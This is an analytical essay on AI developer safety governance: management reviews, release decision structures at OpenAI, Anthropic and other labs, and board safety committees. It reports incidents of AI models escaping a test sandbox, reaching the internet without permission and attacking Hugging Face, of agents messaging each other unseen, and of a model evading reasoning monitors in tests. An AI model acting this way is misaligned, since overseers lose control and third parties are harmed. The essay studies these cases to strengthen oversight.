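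More recent summaries are more favorable to walk rounds. Foster and Mazur's (2023) systematic review, *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes*, covered 12 studies from 2005 to 2018 and found improvements in how hospitals ran and in their culture, according to *Leadership walkarounds improve operational, cultural outcomes*, AONL's summary for nurse leaders. The review suggests that Tucker and Singer's negative result isn't typical, but only one of the 12 studies examined clinical outcomes, so it leaves open whether patients were any safer.

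### Fewer injuries, but for which reason?

Studies of certified safety systems measure injuries, an outcome the hospital experiments lack. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for US workplaces. They found that workplaces that were already safer were more likely to get certified, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have overstated the standard's benefit.

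To deal with this, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. BSI, a certification company, says the sample included roughly 300 certified establishments.

This is the best evidence that a management system of this kind can do some good. But matching can only remove differences that show up in the data. Suppose a factory hires a determined new manager who repairs the dangerous machines and also applies for the certificate. A matched comparison could then mistake the effect of the manager's work for an effect of the standard.

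A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 uncertified ones and found a much weaker relationship.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In the Spanish study, only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified companies had more of them. This does not show that the standard causes deaths, because certification was more common in dangerous industries, where companies have more reason to show that they take safety seriously. That selection probably made the standard look worse than it was, whereas selection in the American data made it look better. The Spanish study is also much weaker evidence about cause and effect than the American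 data because it did not follow companies before and after certification.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification at 211 US-listed manufacturers, especially where operations were complex and closely interdependent. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, which also have complex operations, though factory accidents have little in common with the misuse of a model.

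The results of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, depend on how well a plant implements it. In facility-level data, certified plants as a group have performed no better than uncertified ones, but plants that implemented the standard well have done better. Yin and Schmeidler's survey of managers found a similar pattern. On five-point scales, each extra point for building the standard into daily work was associated with about 0.2 points more environmental improvement, and each extra point for setting and tracking performance goals with about 0.3. The managers rated both their own implementation and its results, so optimistic managers would have inflated both associations.

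None of this evidence isolates the effect of management reviews, because a certified system also includes risk assessments, training, audits and accident investigations. The 20% reduction in injuries might come almost entirely from better guards on machines, or the guards might exist only because leaders approved the money for them at a review. To measure the effect of the reviews separately, researchers would need companies that had everything else in the system but no reviews, and a company can't get certified without them.

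Factory injuries happen often enough for managers to learn from them. If a safety measure fails, the next quarter's injury figures may show it. An AI developer hopes never to see the worst outcomes, so its executives can hold poor reviews for years without the results showing it.

### Where executive attention helped

In Tucker and Singer's study, nurses saw more improvement in areas where executives took responsibility for a larger share of the fixes. The estimated difference between areas where executives were responsible for fixing all of the problems and areas where they were responsible for none was 0.79 points. (The paper gives this as the effect of a 23-percentage-point rise, but the regression appears to imply about 0.18 points for a rise of that size.) More visits did not go with better ratings, and the estimate was, if anything, slightly negative, which fits the view that executives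 need to do more than visit.

Unlike front-line staff, executives can release money, give people time away from their normal work and make another department change its habits. If a safety team at an AI developer can't repeat a test it knows it needs because a product team has reserved the computing power, an executive can settle the matter in a day.

But nobody assigned the responsibility at random, so executives may have taken on more problems in areas where they already got on well with the staff. The share of problems solved also made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for the executives' role, which counts against the theory that nurses were responding to the fixes. Perhaps nurses cared about who was trying, or some solutions may have changed little, such as the nine recorded at one hospital that were to "educate staff".

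The worst cases show how procedure can displace action. In one emergency department, the manager spent an entire safety meeting on priority scores and left no time to discuss solutions. Nurses' ratings there fell from 4.4 to 3.0. At another hospital, a patient safety committee had to confirm each problem before anyone could work on it, and ratings in the emergency department fell from 4.3 to 2.0. By contrast, managers on one ward moved medicine preparation to a larger room after staff complained that two nurses could not work in the old one at the same time. Ratings rose from 3.6 to 4.7. Tucker and Singer picked these cases for their extreme results, so the cases illustrate the pattern but do not prove it.

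Telling staff what happened afterwards also seems to matter. *Association between culture of patient safety and burnout in pediatric hospitals* cites research at 31 US hospitals linking walk rounds with feedback to better safety culture and less fatigue. According to a summary of a later review on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, failing to follow up on concerns may erode safety culture.

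Tucker and Singer found that, among 24 areas that had scored their problems, those whose fixes included more easy ones did better, while solving more of the most serious problems made no detectable difference. Small fixes build skill and trust, and major accidents often result from several minor faults combined. Still, it would be dangerous for AI developers to copy this approach directly. Nurses notice a new isolation cart within days, but an AI developer's staff may never notice that better protection of model weights prevented a theft. A developer that cleared the easy items first could have a satisfied workforce, a high closure rate and a serious gap that stayed open for a year. A sensible rule would be to let teams fix small problems themselves without waiting for the review, and to assign each severe one to a named executive.

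Pay may matter more than reporting lines. Russo and Harrison (2005) studied US electronics plants, examining direct reporting between plant managers and environmental managers, coordination with business strategists, and pay linked to environmental performance. Only the link to plant managers' pay was associated with lower toxic emissions, and further analysis suggested that plants might instead have changed their organisation in response to their emissions. At an AI developer, a bonus for low measured risk could also encourage managers to measure less.

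### A test that AI developers could run

None of these studies took place at an AI developer. AI companies publish some useful information about their own compliance. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. But these disclosures don't show what executives would have done without a scheduled review. A developer could find out with two fairly cheap experiments.

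The simpler experiment would test Tucker and Singer's most useful finding, that making an executive responsible for a problem gets it fixed. Each time internal audit or the risk team records a moderate safety problem, a random draw would assign it to an executive or to the usual team lead. Severe problems would be excluded and always go to an executive. After 60 days, auditors who did not know who was responsible would check whether the fix worked.

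The number of problems needed is manageable. Suppose that team leads fix half of them in time and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the standard formula for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.7, n is about 90 problems in each group, or 180 in total. The hospitals in Tucker and Singer's study recorded 1,245 problems in 18 months, so a large developer could probably collect 180 within a year.

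Testing the review itself is harder. The company would randomly assign teams to two groups for 18 months. Executives would hold a quarterly review with each team in the first group. For the second group, they would receive the same papers on the same dates but have no scheduled meeting, though they might still meet after an incident or a worrying test result. Because both groups supply the same information, any difference between them would come from the scheduled meetings. The second group would join the reviews at the end, so that no team loses out permanently.

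The outcomes should measure how executives behave. Before each round, internal audit would read the full test results and record the three most important weaknesses in each team's papers in a sealed list. It would then count how many of them any executive raised in a meeting or by email. Staff would record their recommended decision in advance, so that auditors could see whether executives changed it and whether the change addressed a real weakness. Auditors would also track late safety actions and any people or computing power that executives moved. A short anonymous survey could ask staff whether raising a concern leads to anything. The company should also track the drawbacks of the reviews, including the staff hours they take and release delays that turned out to be unnecessary.

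This version needs more data because problems within one team resemble each other. If each team has ten problems and the correlation between them is 0.1, the required number of problems rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 170 in each group. That is roughly 35 teams altogether, compared with 23 units in the Texas trial. Few developers have that many teams doing work risky enough to review, so several companies might have to pool their results. An outside researcher should hold the data and publish the plan beforehand, since a company will be tempted to withhold results that make its executives look disengaged.

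The two groups would affect each other somewhat because the same executives would deal with both. An executive who learns in one team's review to ask about better tools may ask every other team as well, which would make the reviews look less useful than they are. The experiment couldn't show whether reviews prevent catastrophes, which are too rare to count, but it could show whether executives were still finding the weaknesses on the sealed lists as often at the sixth review as at the first. Five of the seven hospitals had given up within three years, so a developer that got a good result after 18 months should keep counting how many of the listed weaknesses executives find.

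## Who decides inside the company

A review can expose a serious weakness and still change nothing if nobody involved has the power to stop a release. At a frontier developer, a technical team typically tests the model and writes up the results, an internal group of experts recommends what to do, and a senior executive decides. Companies differ in how much power they give the experts and in how clearly they separate advice from decisions.

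### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI (2023) created a Preparedness team to work on catastrophic risks and a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to advise on them in the first version of its safety framework. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the detailed procedure. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, but in November *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described the same division of powers.

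The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, each with two thresholds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" level would create an unprecedented kind of threat. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

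Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. They must include any observation that affects how to read the scores. In the invented example, where a model scored 54% on a hacking test with a threshold of 60%, the engineer's note about better tools should therefore reach the SAG. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts. A score below the threshold isn't conclusive, because OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

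If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk, although a board committee can halt a release. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster".

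The SAG has more power earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how each ability could lead to severe harm, and decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. But a member who objects to a launch may need the chief executive's goodwill to be reappointed. The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is reasonable for a company with products to ship, but it encourages the group to recommend the smallest fix.

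OpenAI has decent reasons for letting its chief executive act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If the SAG could block a decision by never giving an opinion, it would in effect have a veto, and waiting for a committee could be dangerous in an emergency. However, the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases, and the exception applies to releasing a model as well as to withdrawing one. A better rule would let the chief executive bypass the SAG to restrict a model, but not to release it.

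An override would be hard to hide from staff, who can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but does not expressly promise to disclose whether the chief executive followed the advice.

### Why the adviser should not also decide

Before releasing a model, a company must judge how dangerous it is and whether the danger is worth accepting. An executive who makes both judgements at once can let the second affect the first. With a launch three weeks away, for example, a test result of 54% can seem comfortably below a limit of 60%. Campos and colleagues want the senior people who advise on risk to be separate from those who decide, because they expect executives without independent advisers to put deadlines and performance targets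 ahead of safety.

Separating the roles also gives the directors useful evidence. Suppose the adviser writes that better tools would probably take the model over the threshold, and the chief executive releases it anyway. The directors can then see that the chief executive knowingly accepted a risk, and can ask why. If one person had done both jobs, the directors would see only a report that the model was below the threshold.

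The separation has drawbacks. An adviser who doesn't answer for the company's performance can be too cautious without facing the consequences, and executives may learn to discount the advice. Campos and colleagues suggest arrangements that would help, including a senior committee for risk decisions, clear rules for when to proceed, and a quick way to escalate changes in the level of risk. Agreeing on the rules before the results come in leaves both sides less room to argue for the outcome they prefer.

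### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer much more formal power than the SAG has, but separates advice from decisions less clearly. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer decides on each Risk Report jointly with the chief executive and approves relevant decisions about individual models. The officer also checks whether major contracts comply with the policy and whether the safety work has enough resources. The officer proposes changes to the policy, settles how to interpret it and receives reports that staff have broken it.

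A company can ignore a group that only makes recommendations more easily than an officer whose approval it needs. But the officer interprets the rules, applies them and hears complaints about how they were applied. An officer who interpreted a threshold too generously in order to allow a release might be the first person to receive a complaint about it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff take complaints to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one of the recipients must be a director. The more independent advice comes from internal experts and reviewers, whose comments go to the board along with the decision.

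The policy doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, so either could block a release. It also doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer, and a veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the share prospectus who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy fills much of this gap, but it is voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

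The two companies also differ over arguments based on what competitors do. Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on such an argument. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but its framework does not require the board to approve it. Anthropic's rule is better because executives competing with a rival are badly placed to judge whether the rival's behaviour excuses their own.

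### What the other developers publish

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among the companies that agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks, as Campos and colleagues recount. Google DeepMind already had one. The versions these five published in 2025 were generally less specific than OpenAI's or Anthropic's about who decides, though the companies may have changed the details since.

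Microsoft came closest to OpenAI's arrangement. Staff sent their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who made the final decision or delegated it. At Amazon, the senior vice president for the team developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel had to be told about a result above a critical threshold. This has the advantage of informing two people outside the development team. Meta left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.

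Google DeepMind's framework gave several examples of councils that might review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold, including its AGI Safety Council, but didn't specify which would make the final decision. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, provided for a risk owner in each main area, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, though a risk owner does not necessarily have the power to stop a release.

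| Company | Adviser | Decider | What must be escalated | What is undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Every recommendation by the group, to the decider | Whether the decider followed the advice |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Every Risk Report, to the board and the Trust | What happens if the two disagree, and who can dismiss the officer |
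| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | One or more internal councils | The response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold | Which council has the last word |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Assessments of high-risk models, with a recommendation | Which officers decide |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | The assessment of remaining risk | Who is on the team |
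| Amazon (2025) | The evaluation team | Senior leadership | Any result above a critical threshold | Whether one leader can block a release |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners for each area | Not clearly named | Not clearly specified | Who makes the final release decision |

If a release goes wrong, a director or regulator will want to know who approved it, and they can't learn that from a framework that refers only to "senior leadership". A company with a vague framework may still make good decisions. Google's councils, for example, could be more demanding than a named executive.

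### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The adviser depends on the people who run the tests, and in August 2026 a dispute broke out over how OpenAI had organised them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), responsibility had moved to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of a planned public share sale.

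OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

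Both sides agree that separate leads now handle separate subjects, but they disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI's earlier *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems among those who can propose changes to it. The spokesperson's quoted statement mentions one head of safety and no Head of Preparedness. This is only weak evidence of a change at the top, since the post may still exist below Jain, or OpenAI may have combined the two jobs.

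OpenAI still has a central risk function, whatever the team is called, if Jain or someone on her staff reads all the leads' results together and can challenge them. If each lead reports only on one subject and nobody compares the results, OpenAI has lost the most important thing a central team provides, even if the team still formally exists. The public statements don't show which is the case.

### One central team or many owners

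The best argument for a central team is that risks combine. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get around the company's monitoring or its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where it tests models. That would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A cyber lead might think mainly about criminals using the model, while a self-improvement lead watches how much it speeds up research. Both could do their jobs well without anyone checking whether the model could escape its sandbox.

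OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026, when its unreleased models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reported reorganisation came weeks later, so it was not the cause. OpenAI had a central team at the time, so the breach is, if anything, slight evidence against relying on one.

The argument for spreading responsibility for safety across teams is that the people closest to a model can do the most to reduce its risks. A biologist working alongside the engineers can suggest different training data while it is still easy to change. A reviewer in a central office may see the model only after training has finished, when the remaining options are to add a filter or delay the launch. Teams with this responsibility also find it harder to treat safety as another department's job.

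A risk owner within a team usually depends on the team's leader for pay, promotion and computing power. If the leader wants to launch and the owner disagrees, the owner has to object to their own boss. Owners may also use different standards for "acceptable" risk, such as one for cyberattacks and another for pathogens, so the chief executive cannot compare the two.

Campos and colleagues recommend that companies have a central function as well as individual risk owners. This function would track all the risks, question executives' decisions and prepare the information for the board. They also recommend a risk register, a continuously updated list of every risk with its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and a plan with deadlines. The register makes it easier to notice when a risk, such as "model escapes during testing", has no owner.

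This seems the best arrangement for a large developer. OpenAI's description of its leads and their common boss is compatible with it, as long as the head of safety can demand raw results and doesn't have to defend safeguards her own staff built.

### The case for a chief risk officer

The main argument for a chief risk officer who is separate from both research and product is that the person judging the risk should have no stake in the result. A head of research wants to train the next model, and a head of product wants to release it. Even a head of safety may have a stake, because a finding that the safeguards are too weak reflects badly on the safety team's work. A chief risk officer can more easily admit that something does not work because they build neither the models nor the safeguards.

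Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published arrangements clearly provide the kind of chief risk officer that Campos and colleagues describe. They say the officer should make no risk decisions, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions. At OpenAI, Jain leads a group of research leaders, and it is unclear from the company's statement whether they assess safeguards, build them or both. Most of the evidence on whether chief risk officers reduce risk comes from banks, where the post is well established.

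The opposing view is that risk staff who work apart from the engineers lose information and influence. Events at OpenAI support the point about information. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use, in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. A separate risk office that relied on the test reports would have missed these failures too.

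OpenAI's new monitoring shows why a chief risk officer needs influence inside the company. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced automated classifiers that examine the activity inside a model at every token, the small pieces of text it processes, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this adds about 20% to the computing required. A training run that would have taken 50 days then takes the equivalent of 60 on the same machines. A chief risk officer can recommend using the extra computing, but whoever controls the computers has to agree. Designing the classifiers also takes engineers who know the model well.

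Putting risk staff in the engineering teams, but not under those teams' managers, would solve the information problem. They would attend the research meetings and read the raw logs, while the chief risk officer decided their pay and promotions. They might still come to see things as their colleagues do, so they should probably change teams every year or two.

It is harder to give an adviser influence without also giving them the decision. One option is to let the chief risk officer put a release on hold for ten working days. Only the chief executive could lift the hold early, in writing and with a copy to the board. The chief executive would still make the decision, but could no longer overrule the objection quietly. The risk officer would have some reason not to overuse the power, because holding every launch would soon lose them the board's confidence.

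### Models that never launch

All these arrangements work best when a company plans a public release, because somebody has to approve the launch by a certain date. Internal use often has no such approval point, because it can expand in steps that each look too minor to bring to the chief executive. For example, three researchers might try a new model, then their department might adopt it, and a month later someone might connect it to the company's code.

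OpenAI's rules cover part of this. The Preparedness Framework applies to significant agents that only staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. It also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully when a model with High hacking ability is used internally on a large scale. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, which is useful because it identifies in advance what should reopen the decision. But that framework's risk assessment covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

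The Hugging Face breach happened before any release decision. OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had chosen its precautions for the test using an estimate of the model's abilities that the test was partly meant to check. A procedure that starts when the advisory group receives the results cannot protect anyone from harm during the test.

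OpenAI did slow down afterwards, before a launch required it to. On August 7, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. By August 18, it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training continued, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level.

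These pauses are good evidence that executives can stop valuable work for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that the procedure works, because they followed a serious breach. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had also expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level.

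In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Treating internal deployment as a separate stage should help, as long as a named executive decides when a model enters it. Anthropic's officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't define which internal uses are relevant. Anthropic's Risk Reports review some of those decisions, but only after they are made.

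Companies could create the missing deadline by making permission for internal use expire. For any model more capable than those already assessed, a permission would name the users, the tools the model can reach and the executive responsible, and would last 30 days. The advisory group would comment before each renewal. Access would end unless someone renewed the permission, whereas under an open-ended permission the model stays in use until someone objects. Researchers would lose some time, and a busy executive might start renewing permissions without reading them. But an engineer who decided in the third week to connect the model to the company's code would need a new permission, even if no customer would ever use the model.

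## Board safety committees at AI developers

The executives who release models answer to the board, and a few AI developers have a board committee for safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has unusually strong formal powers. It can halt a release even when the company's own safety thresholds would allow it. This power did not apply when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because there was no release to halt.

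### How to design a committee

A committee that can only advise is the weakest kind because the chief executive can ignore it, although ignoring written advice looks bad if something later goes wrong. Other committees can delay a release, require changes to it or forbid it. Even the power to delay is serious, because a model released six months late may have lost much of its commercial value.

It also matters what happens when the committee doesn't act. If a release needs the committee's approval, it can't go ahead while the directors are waiting for an answer. If the committee can only halt a release, the launch goes ahead unless the directors act, so executives have less reason to tell them anything early. Requiring approval can delay harmless products, but a charter can limit this by exempting small updates and letting the chair approve urgent security fixes alone.

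Members of a board safety committee should have no job at the company and no financial interest in what the committee decides. A chief executive who sits on the committee oversees their own decisions, and staff may hesitate to criticise a launch in front of a chief executive who wants it. At least one or two members also need to know enough about AI to understand why a test result is worrying. Such people are hard to find outside the industry, so a ban on all past ties would exclude many of the best candidates. It seems better to bar current financial interests and allow former employment.

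Most directors are part-time and may not have time to read all the safety material. After the July attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Reading both at three minutes a page takes more than six hours, and the METR and Redwood analysis covers only July 7 to 13. A director with a full-time job elsewhere can read that much after one incident, but not for every model, audit and near miss.

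A staff of two or three analysts would help the committee a great deal, because they could read the full test results and point directors to the weak spots. The analysts should work for the committee and not depend on executives for pay or promotion, or they will have the same reasons as other employees to soften bad news.

The charter should also let the committee request any document and question any employee without going through the chief executive. The committee should meet on fixed dates, before each major release, and after each serious incident. Any member should be able to call a meeting, since executives may be reluctant to hold one.

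### What management reviews should pass on

The committee should meet within about two weeks of each management review. It should receive the same papers the executives did, along with the executives' decisions and any dissent, because a new summary written for the directors might omit caveats.

In the hypothetical case of the model that scored 54%, the chief executive truthfully told the committee that the model was below the threshold. Suppose the two previous models had scored 30% and 42%. Directors told only "below threshold" would not know that scores were rising or that the engineer had written a note about better tools, and they would have no reason to ask about either.

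OpenAI's earlier board seems to have had an extreme form of this problem. Helen Toner, who voted as a director to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lopatto reported for The Verge that Toner had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Toner was a party to the dispute with Altman, so her view of his motives may be partial. But if the board learned of ChatGPT from social media, it can't have reviewed the product's safety before release.

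A milder form is common in other industries. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, written by four advisers and academics who work with boards, describes boards that leave AI to the chief technology officer and get a "sanitized two-page update" every quarter.

If directors are sent everything, executives can bury a bad result in hundreds of pages. The committee's own analysts should therefore write a short covering note, and at each meeting the directors should pick one result and question the person who ran the test. The directors will learn something about that result, and staff will know that any result could be picked at a later meeting.

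The committee's requests then need to go back to management. If the directors ask for a retest, it should appear on the agenda of the next management review with an owner and a deadline.

Staff should report serious incidents to the committee's chair without waiting for the next quarterly meeting. If a model leaves its test environment, they should call the chair within a day, even if they are still unsure what happened. The chair will have to accept that most such calls will turn out to concern something minor.

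### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. The committee began as an adviser to the board and was led by directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. Altman was also the chief executive, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's projects.

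In August 2024, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Sam Altman was still on the committee, alongside company technical experts and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. OpenAI said the committee's task was still to make recommendations.

A month later, OpenAI agreed to make the committee an independent committee of the board, as it had recommended after a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Peters reported in The Verge that Kolter would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee could delay a launch. In a later account of its commitments, OpenAI (2025) described this as the authority to delay a release "until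 safety concerns are resolved".

OpenAI clearly improved its safety committee by removing the chief executive from it and giving it the power to delay releases. But the company made these changes voluntarily and could presumably have reversed them on its own. Reversing them became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the consent of two state attorneys general to restructure.

### The memorandum with California

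In its restructuring, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for the state not objecting. Several of the terms concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which became a committee of the Foundation.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains unclear |
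|---|---|---|
| Duty | On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Which issues count |
| Approval | A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | What the contract covers, since OpenAI has not published it |
| Releases | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit it | Whether it can also stop a training run or internal use |
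| Information | The SSC's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives what those directors receive | Whether the SSC can demand papers the company's board has not seen |
| Resources | The company must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | How much of this goes to the SSC |

The power to halt a release that meets the company's thresholds is valuable because thresholds can't cover everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble. When staff told Astra to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's framework tracks three other abilities and doesn't directly measure this one, but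 a committee could reasonably hold back a model because of it. The overview does not mention the committee, so whether the directors discussed the problem is unknown.

The approval right could be even more powerful if executives must get approval before they act. The memorandum defines the right partly by "current practice" before the restructuring, which OpenAI also has not described in detail. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. The terms fit that description, but they could also fit a committee that is active mainly in the last weeks before a launch.

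The information term is limited because it entitles Kolter only to the safety information that the company's board receives. If the board receives only a summary, he is entitled to no more than that. The resources term could make up for this because it covers access to the company's employees and research. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, so it can insist on a proper staff for the committee.

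OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes similar terms with Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

### Paul Christiano joins

Kolter was the only director to sit solely on the Foundation's board until September 9, 2026, when OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a full director of the Foundation, sits on the SSC and observes the company's board without a vote. He is also a senior technical adviser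 at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. In that job, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that one reason he accepted was the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, which he believes is meaningful in the very near future. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these figures express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

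OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then build better successors, which might speed up progress enormously. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano considers recent incidents evidence that this worry is more than theoretical.

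He does not think that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that by joining he neither endorses nor criticises the company's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

Christiano has the expertise to tell whether a reassuring test result deserves much trust, and the lack of such expertise is one of the main weaknesses of ordinary boards. He and Kolter also make it harder for executives to dismiss an objection as a misunderstanding. One risk is that the other members will simply defer to the two specialists, but a committee without specialists would have to defer to management.

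### The attack on Hugging Face

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking internal tests of hacking ability. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's agreements with the two states, reports that about 700 AI agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in one weekend. The table combines the group's account with OpenAI's.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Disclosed role of the SSC |
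|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw signs that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | None |
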